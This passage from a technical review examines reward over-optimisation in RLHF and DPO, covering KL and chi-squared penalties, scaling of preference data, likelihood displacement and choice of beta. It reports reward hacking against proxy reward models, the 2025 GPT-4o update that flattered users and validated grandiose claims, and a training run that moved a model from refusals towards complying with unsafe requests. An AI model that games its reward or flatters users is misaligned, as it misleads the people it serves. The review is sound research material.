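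Some of this movement may be unrelated to reward. Suppose that the reference is equally likely to use either of two synonyms at ten places in a response, and the tuned policy always uses the first. This adds 10 × log 2 = 6.9 nats of KL divergence, more than best-of-1,000 sampling does, without changing the proxy or gold reward. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour greatly while adding very few nats. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

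### The penalty acted like early stopping

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty weight β, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference. But at any given KL, the gold reward was the same for every value of β, so a penalised run did no better than an unpenalised run stopped at the same distance.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, and so widened the gap between proxy and gold. The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, because the penalised optimum π* has the highest mean proxy reward of any policy at its KL from the reference. If another policy had more reward at the same KL, it would score higher on the penalised objective. The penalty steers training towards changes that raise the proxy reward most per nat of KL. In this experiment, the additional proxy reward came with no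 measurable improvement in quality.

Distance from the reference still matters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that stopping at a chosen KL is itself an implicit form of KL regularisation. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped only by limiting how far the policy moved, and that stopping early did this equally well. Neither method finds the peak in true quality, which a developer can locate only by measuring something closer to the gold reward.

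Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's clipping also slows the growth of KL from the reference, and they could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

Some later experiments fit their account. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with publicly available models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With one proxy, a penalty of β = 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but kept the gold reward well below the level reached with weaker penalties. Combining five proxies cautiously, for example by using the lowest of their scores, made the reward harder to exploit, so β = 0.01 was enough to eliminate over-optimisation without a notable loss in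 quality.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a strong penalty can keep a policy too close to the reference. In online DPO, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Proxy and gold ratings rose together across this range, so the policies had probably not reached the distance at which quality starts to fall.

The results in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues found that a tuned penalty beat no penalty even when they stopped every run early, and that periodically replacing the reference gave a higher gold reward than any fixed β they tried. So the way a policy reaches a given distance from the reference can affect its quality, at least with their models and settings.

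Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, give a reason to expect this. They estimated which tokens could plausibly appear in the responses that the reward model had learned from. The proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons involving responses made up entirely of these supported tokens, and in 58.1% of comparisons involving responses with at least one unsupported token. They then trained a policy with PPO while assigning the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens. Its gold reward kept rising beyond the KL distances at which penalised policies had begun to get worse. KL distance does not measure whether a policy has moved into text that the reward model can judge.

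### How much preference data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the attainable gain in gold reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. Under this formula, letting the policy move further from the reference raises the attainable gain only until K reaches log M, after which the amount of data limits it.

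They derive this from a simple model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns μ on average. Another policy sees the M comparisons before choosing. Its gain over the reference can't exceed

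s·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof establishes one limit from the KL budget and another from the data.

The limit from the KL budget rests on a standard inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any quantity f,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f].

Let Q describe the reference's choices and P the informed policy's, and let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The reference's choices don't depend on the rewards, which are normal, so the logarithm is at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

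gain ≤ K/t + t·s²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s·√(2K). Reward can therefore grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, which helps explain the pattern earlier experiments found. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit. With a perfect proxy and n = 1,000, it gains about 3.2 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 3.4 at the same KL.

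The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any other response, whose expected reward is still μ. The best the policy can do is pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most s·√(2·log N) on average. A similar calculation that accounts for the varying number of suitable responses gives a limit of s·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

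Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen dataset can come close to the combined limit. They take about √(2M) responses and rank them by comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. When K and p√M are large, the gain is about s·√(2·min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise.

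The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. The table gives the limits when p = 1, so that every response suits every prompt.

| Comparisons, M | KL budget beyond which the data sets the limit, in nats | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4 |

A hundredfold increase in data adds log 100 (4.6 nats) to the budget, whatever its starting size. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only 21%. With the dataset that Aouad and colleagues construct, the same increase adds 2.3 nats. The budgets in the table are not targets for PPO, because PPO may use many nats on changes that don't increase reward.

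The model explains why gains stop, but not why quality then falls. An ideal proxy gives the average reward μ to any response it has no information about, so optimising against it does not favour such responses. However, a trained reward model may score some of them far too highly.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 responses to each, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. Training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, from two prompts, to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

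For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fits were similar when, instead of picking the best sampled response, the researchers reweighted the responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the penalised optimum. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the formula still explained at least about 95% of the variation.

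These results are strong evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over such a short range log M and √(log M) are both close to straight lines. The square root fitted better for the two larger proxies when labels were noiseless, but neither form fitted clearly better for the smallest. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the benefit comes from more varied prompts as well as more comparisons. They trained no policies and used no human preferences, so it remains unclear how far the formula applies to PPO on human data.

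### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of a real product have no gold model to show them when quality has peaked. OpenAI met this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In an example Lambert gives, the model congratulated a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

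The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. These ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

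Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and optimised it harder, whereas in this episode OpenAI changed the proxy itself. OpenAI doesn't report the KL distance or penalty strength, so it is unclear whether a tighter KL limit would have helped. In both the experiments and this episode, the available measures improved while the intended quality fell.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and users who tried the model in a small test seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing the reward's bias. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong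 decision and said that it would block future releases over problems of this kind, even when test results look good.

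## How DPO uses the reference policy, and why it still over-optimises

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known direct alignment method. Such methods train on preference data without a separate reward model, and standard DPO also generates no new responses during training. Its loss comes from the same penalised objective that PPO maximises and explicitly includes the reference policy, but it contains no KL divergence. Policies trained with DPO can move far from the reference, and their quality rises and then falls much as it does in reinforcement learning.

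### From the penalised optimum to a loss

The formula for the optimal policy π* makes the reward equal to β times the log ratio of π* to π_ref, plus β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. However, the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

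r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

*Direct Preference Optimization* takes the usual loss for training a reward model and puts the right-hand side above in place of the reward difference, and the policy being trained in place of the unknown π*. The loss is then

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · m)], where
m = log[π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] − log[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

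The margin m is the policy's log odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, minus the reference's log odds. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls these two terms the policy margin and the reference margin. The reference margin never changes, so a trainer can compute it once for each pair and store it. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so m is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair.

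The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that the policy makes more probable than the reference does, and negative for those it makes less probable. A DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model, because comparing the implicit rewards of two responses predicts which one people would prefer.

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β · σ(−βm) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

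Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The update's weight, σ(−βm), is the probability under the implicit reward that the rejected response is the better one, so it starts at one half and shrinks as the implicit reward favours the preferred response more strongly. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

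In reinforcement learning, β multiplies a divergence that the trainer estimates from the policy's own responses. In DPO, β sets the margin m that minimises the average loss. Suppose that 75% of people prefer y_w to y_l. The average loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.75, which means m = (log 3)/β. At β = 1, the policy's odds of y_w over y_l should be 3 times the reference's. At β = 0.1, the margin is 11 nats, and the odds should be 3¹⁰ times the reference's, or about 59,000 times. The change per token is small because these odds are for whole responses, and 11 nats spread over two responses of 100 tokens each is about 0.05 nats per token. At β = 0.01, the margin is 110 nats.

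A value of β is easier to interpret in DPO because the implicit reward is always in units of the log odds of a preference, whereas a reward model's scores can have any spread.

### Two policies with the same loss

The loss depends on the policy only through the margins of the recorded pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain only one comparison, between the first two.

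| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Absent from the data | Margin | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| Second policy | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 0.86 |

Both trained policies make the preferred response ten times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss at every β. The first has moved probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, as a developer would hope. The second has halved the probability of the preferred response and put most of its probability on a response that is not in the preference data. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is almost three times as large, but this does not increase its loss.

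This seems to contradict the derivation, which began with a KL penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that a DPO policy is the KL-regularised optimum of its own implicit reward, but this is true of any policy, because multiplying π_ref by the exponential of the implicit reward over β gives π back. For the second policy, the implicit reward is β log 3.9, or 1.36β, for the absent response and −0.69β for the preferred response. The policy is exactly optimal for a reward that ranks the absent response highest of the three, and the data neither support this reward nor rule it out.

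A reward model trained on the same comparison would also have to extrapolate to estimate the third response's quality. But if PPO raises the probability of that response during policy optimisation, the response turns up in the samples and its log ratio raises the penalty. Standard DPO draws no samples from the policy, so probability can shift to the third response without being measured. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO's KL constraint as holding only at the optimum and not during training.

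Even at the optimum, the constraint helps only if the optimum is unique. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that a related loss has a unique optimum, assuming that the preference data cover every response the reference policy can produce and that the trained policy produces no others. They also gave an example with three responses, one of them absent from the data, in which infinitely many policies reach the minimum. A language model gives some probability to practically every string of tokens, so real preference data always omit some possible responses, as in that example.

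### Near-certain preferences, and IPO's fixed margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified another weakness, which affects even the responses in the data. If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives y_l zero probability, however large β is.

This can happen even when people's preferences are not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y_w, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Preference datasets typically have one label per pair, and a single label always looks unanimous. The logarithm of the odds also magnifies small differences near certainty. Raising the chance of being preferred from 99% to about 99.75% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 80%.

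Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less exposed to this problem because reward models underfit. Developers regularise these models, which give finite scores even when the labels for a pair are unanimous. This unintentionally moderates the policy as well. DPO lacks this moderating effect because it has no separate reward model.

The argument concerns the limit of endless training. In a finite run, β still matters because a larger β makes the weight σ(−βm) shrink sooner as the margin m grows. The weight falls below 1% at a margin of about 46 nats when β = 0.1, and at about 460 nats when β = 0.01.

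Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the source of the data. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so no difference in reward can be infinite. For example, suppose that the source produces two responses equally often and people always prefer the first. The first beats a random draw with probability 3/4, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the second does so with probability 1/4. The difference is 1/2, and dividing by β gives the best margin, 1/(2β). On recorded pairs the loss becomes

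L_IPO = E[(m − 1/(2β))²].

IPO's target margin is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. Overshooting the target raises IPO's loss, whereas in DPO a wider margin always lowers the loss on a pair. With a uniform reference over the two responses, IPO's optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of 1 at all three values of β.

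One experiment compared DPO and IPO on three responses, a, b and c, with one comparison of each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. Response c never won a comparison, and DPO drove its probability to zero. In a dataset where each response appears in only one comparison, half of all responses never win.

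IPO controls how far the two responses in a pair separate, but it does not constrain where the rest of the probability goes. In the table above, the margin is log 10, which is IPO's target when β is about 0.22. At that value both policies have an IPO loss of zero, even though one of them puts 78% of its mass on the absent response.

### Measuring over-optimisation without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether the method over-optimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from the TL;DR dataset and Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to each model on the same task and used the result as the reference. They then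 trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data, at seven values of β with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. Their version of the SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − βm), so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin m reaches 1/β.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the policy's win rate was used in place of a gold reward. This set-up has no proxy reward model to compare it with. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the shape of the curves is more reliable than any single point.

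For all three losses, lowering β let the policy move further from the reference, and the win rate of its summaries rose with KL divergence and then fell. The decline also appeared within single runs. At wide KL budgets, Rafailov and colleagues got their best results after about 25% of the epoch, and the win rate fell afterwards while the divergence kept growing. With their batch size of 128, an epoch lasts about 720 steps, so the best checkpoint came at around step 180, soon after the 150-step learning-rate warmup ended. Repeated passes over the data cannot explain this decline, because it began before the model had seen most of the comparisons.

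At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger models, performed worse and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation. IPO reached lower KL at the same β than DPO and SLiC, which performed similarly to each other. It was also less prone to over-optimisation, and showed little or none with the largest model. Rafailov and colleagues wrote IPO with a target margin of 1/β, twice the original target, so comparing the losses at equal β if anything understates how close IPO keeps the model to the reference.

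The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL fits about as well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for this formula. Smaller experiments with DPO and SLiC on Google's Gemma 2 model and a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations gave similar curves.

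Training statistics were of little use for detecting over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between the win rate and how often the implicit reward ranked the two responses in a pair correctly. For IPO they found a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was just as uninformative, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss could easily pick an over-optimised one.

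Response length accounted for part of the over-optimisation. Human labellers often favour longer summaries, and DPO tends to exaggerate this bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more at tight KL budgets than at wide ones. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses. Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

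### Why probability ends up on responses outside the data

The example with three responses generalises. Each response to a prompt has a change in log-probability, log π − log π_ref, and a comparison constrains only the difference between two of these changes. Lowering both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, provided that other responses absorb the freed probability. The matrix with one row for each comparison and one column for each response is therefore rank-deficient, with far too few independent rows to determine the change for every response. The TL;DR data supply at most 92,000 rows, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ responses of 50 tokens.

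Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with contradictory data, in which one person prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, every policy that does the same minimises the loss. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore has the same loss as policies arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1), which put nearly all the probability on a third response that appears in no comparison.

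This proves that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training finds them. A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on one also changes the probabilities of others, possibly for the better. To see what happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree in which each path is a sequence of three choices among three actions, giving 27 paths. The actions represent tokens, and the paths represent responses. They fine-tuned a small recurrent neural network on three demonstrated paths, then trained it on one preference between two of them, using each loss at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

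A substantial share of the probability moved to paths that were in neither the demonstrations nor the preference, and it tended to concentrate on a few of them. The probability of the demonstrated paths often fell. The pattern was similar at every β. DPO's results varied a lot between repetitions, and in some runs the preferred path kept much of its probability, as one would expect if the loss does not determine the outcome and the result depends on randomness in training. A single preference is extremely little data, but a language model has even less preference data relative to the number of possible responses.

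Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a reason why a low β makes matters worse. DPO implicitly assigns a value to every partial response, based on how good its continuations seem to be. If q is the value of continuing with a particular token, the value of the partial response is

β log Σ π_ref(token) · exp(q/β),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, including ones that never come next in the data. With a large β this is close to the average of q under the reference. As β falls it approaches the largest q, so a single overestimated token can determine the value of everything before it. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data, had long known a similar problem.

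### When both probabilities fall

In many runs, DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. The margin grows only because the rejected response's probability falls faster, as it did for the second policy in the three-response example.

Part of the decline follows from the way developers usually prepare the reference. If they first fine-tune it on the preferred responses, those responses look roughly like samples from the reference. The average log ratio on them is then

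E[log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x))] ≈ −KL(π_ref‖π),

which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has moved at all. So on average preferred responses must become less probable, even if the policy is improving. This reasoning doesn't apply when the preferred responses come from another source, such as a stronger model, because the reference may give them too little probability to begin with.

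Text that the two responses share is another reason. If both begin with the same sentence, its log-probability appears in both log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) and cancels in the margin, so the loss has no term that keeps the sentence probable. For example, if a polite and a curt refusal of a dangerous request open with the same words, DPO would teach the model to continue politely after those words but would not stop the opening from becoming less probable.

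*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this loss of probability from preferred responses likelihood displacement. It is benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and harmful otherwise. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained a model to refuse unsafe prompts, using refusals as the preferred responses. The training instead moved probability from these refusals to responses that complied with the unsafe requests.

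A moderate fall in the preferred responses' probability seems to help in ordinary use. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate rose at first as this probability fell, then declined as it fell further. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same with larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. The best policies gave the preferred responses a middling probability. Those with the widest gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often did worse. For DPO and IPO, quality declined especially after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the data.

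Shi and colleagues attribute the initial benefit to variety. As the recorded responses become less probable, the policy produces a wider range of outputs, and up to a point these suit new prompts better. Policies that kept the preferred responses more probable did better on factual questions, so the best probability for those responses depends on the task.

Some developers, including the makers of Llama 3.1, add a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. This protects against a collapse in that probability but doesn't determine how high it should be. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the term made little difference when it barely changed the probability. When it had a larger effect, the policy could end up with too high a probability and give worse answers.

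They propose two warning signs of over-optimisation that a trainer can monitor without a judge. One is a fall in the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens at each position, and the other is a fall in their total probability. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy rose at first, as probability spread from the preferred response's tokens to plausible alternatives. It later fell, apparently because the preferred tokens had become less probable than the alternatives and probability was concentrating on a few of those. The fall often began when quality peaked. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising but the total probability of the top ten fell, so the model sampled unlikely tokens more often. This can make it switch languages in the middle of an answer. These signs look more useful than the loss or the ranking accuracy, although the experiments judged quality with a reward model, which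 may have had its own biases.

### Choosing β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how sensitive DPO is to β. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other Tulu 2, a Llama 2 derivative, on 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. In each case, the reference was the starting model. They measured quality with the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The table also shows how often the implicit reward, and the policy's probability, was higher for the better response in held-out pairs.

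| β | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 score | Mistral: implicit reward correct | Mistral: policy correct | Tulu 2: AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate |

The best values of β were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 used for earlier models trained on the same data. The margin for error is small, since halving β from its best value lowered Mistral's score by about 4 points and left Tulu 2 worse than before DPO. Both accuracies for Mistral were highest at β = 0.005, where its score had already dropped. This agrees with Rafailov and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to quality.

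The gap between the two accuracies comes from the reference margin. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response e²⁰ times as probable as the preferred one, and training reduces this ratio to e¹⁰. The margin m is then 10, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still far more likely to produce the rejected response. When β is low, reaching a low loss requires margins large enough to make the preferred response more likely in such cases.

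Large margins also distort the probabilities of individual tokens. Liu and colleagues compared each token's probability before and after training. Most changed little, but a few changed enormously, and more did so as β fell. Some tokens became about 22,000 times less probable on average. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so policies with a low β wrote longer answers. With the Mistral model at β = 0.01, the average length rose from 205 to 359 tokens. A constraint on whole responses can allow a few extreme changes while most token probabilities barely move, which may be why the models break down so abruptly.

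*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* describes removing the reference from the loss as a natural reaction to the mismatch between implicit reward and policy. Liu and colleagues tried this while keeping the rest of the DPO loss. Without π_ref, the loss corresponds to maximising reward with the KL penalty reduced to an entropy bonus, which rewards variety but not resemblance to the reference. At its best setting, this version scored 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens. DPO at β = 0.01 also beat a model trained with ORPO, which needs no reference and scored 14.7. An earlier DPO model with β = 0.1 scored 13.42, so the choice of β was enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

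Whether a low β is safe also depends on the loss and the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compared several methods on TL;DR and on Anthropic's preference data. At β = 0.01, all the earlier methods over-optimised except χPO, which uses a stronger penalty than KL. The paper's own method, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling to reweight the recorded pairs so that they better represent what the current policy would produce. At β = 0.01, it kept the policy much closer to the reference and showed no decline in quality, even in later epochs. At β = 0.1, it moved the policy further from the reference than the other methods did and performed better. Raychev and colleagues' online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs from the current policy, also did well with a very low β. The two studies used different tasks and models, but both results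 suggest that a weak penalty does less harm when the training signal reflects what the policy currently produces.

### Using a stronger model as the reference

DPO can use a reference other than the starting model. A stronger reference might improve the best result training can achieve, so Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with two stronger references. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 itself scores 20.55 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 34.40. The table gives the best score across values of β.

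| Model being trained | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The strongest reference was not the best one for both models. Mistral gained most from the reference that shares its base model, and Tulu 2 gained slightly from the Llama reference. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 became worse, and at β = 0.1 or less it degenerated. Liu and colleagues infer that the reference has to be similar to the model being trained, perhaps in its architecture or pretraining data, but two models and two references are weak evidence for a general rule. The reference and the model can use different tokenisers (the components that split text into tokens), as Llama 3 and Tulu 2 do, because the loss needs only the reference's log-probability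 for each whole response.

With a suitable stronger reference, the best β rose to 1 for both models, roughly a hundred times the best value for Mistral with itself as reference. At a high β, a small positive margin makes the loss on a pair negligible, so the policy mainly has to separate each pair at least as clearly as the reference does. When the reference is the starting model, the policy meets this requirement almost at once and learns little. A better reference separates the pairs differently, so the policy can still learn from it even at β = 10, where Mistral scored 18.74. Much of the gain is therefore probably a form of imitation, and Mistral's best score stayed just below that of its reference.

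Developers have no established way to predict whether a reference policy will suit a model. Liu and colleagues consider the KL divergence between the two as a possible measure, but warn that estimates are very noisy because there are so many possible responses.

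## Why a KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation

A KL penalty limits how far, on average, the policy moves from the reference, but a policy can stay close to the reference and still exploit the reward model. This can happen if the preference data contain little evidence about a response the policy now produces, if the reward model makes rare but very large errors, or if the reference policy gives some probability to bad behaviour.

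### What the preference data cover

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimisation on limited preference data is avoidable and occurs because existing methods use the data poorly. They study training on a fixed dataset of response pairs, with both responses generated by the reference policy. They assume that people choose between the responses according to the Bradley-Terry model and that gold rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

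Their analysis uses a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the reference's responses represent those of a policy π:

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where E_π is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.01 has a coefficient of 100, and a larger coefficient means worse coverage.

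A method has a single-policy guarantee if the number of comparisons it needs to match a given policy grows with that policy's own coverage coefficient. With an all-policy guarantee, the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent, including policies nobody wants. A method with only the all-policy guarantee could therefore fail because of one badly covered response, even if the data cover a good policy well. A single-policy guarantee also ensures that training never leaves the model much worse than the reference, whose coefficient is 1. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that PPO and DPO depend on all-policy coverage, at least in simplified settings.

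A short calculation shows why coverage matters here more than KL. Suppose that the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the reference's responses. On another policy's responses, its average error is

E_π[|error|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |error|] ≤ √C(π) · ε.

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that the reference's average of (π/π_ref)² equals C(π).

Two policies with nearly the same KL can have very different coefficients. Best-of-7 sampling has a KL of 1.09 nats and a coefficient of 3.8, so the reward model's error can at most roughly double. Another policy gives a probability of 0.1 to a response that the reference produces once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its KL is 1.06 nats, but its coefficient is about 10,000, so the error can grow a hundredfold.

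### Adding a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the coefficient itself. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = C(π) − 1,

which is zero when the two policies are identical. Subtracting it from the reward is a form of pessimism, a principle in offline reinforcement learning of discounting high estimates that rest on little data. The reward model can overestimate a policy by at most about √C · ε, and for every value of C,

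√C · ε − ½βC ≤ ε²/(2β).

If training subtracts ½βC from the reward, the remaining overestimate is small however far the policy has moved from the reference policy. A KL penalty does not ensure this, because C can grow exponentially while the KL grows linearly.

The two penalties also differ in how far they let a single response's probability grow. Let z be the ratio π/π_ref. Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can raise z to exp(R_max/β). Huang and colleagues use the combined penalty β · (½χ² + KL), whose optimal policy satisfies

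r(x,y) = β · (z + log z) + a constant for each prompt.

Probabilities sum to one, so some response must have z ≤ 1, and for that response z + log z is at most 1. No other response's reward is more than R_max higher, so z cannot exceed 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 4 and β = 0.5, this limit is 9, compared with 2,981 for KL alone.

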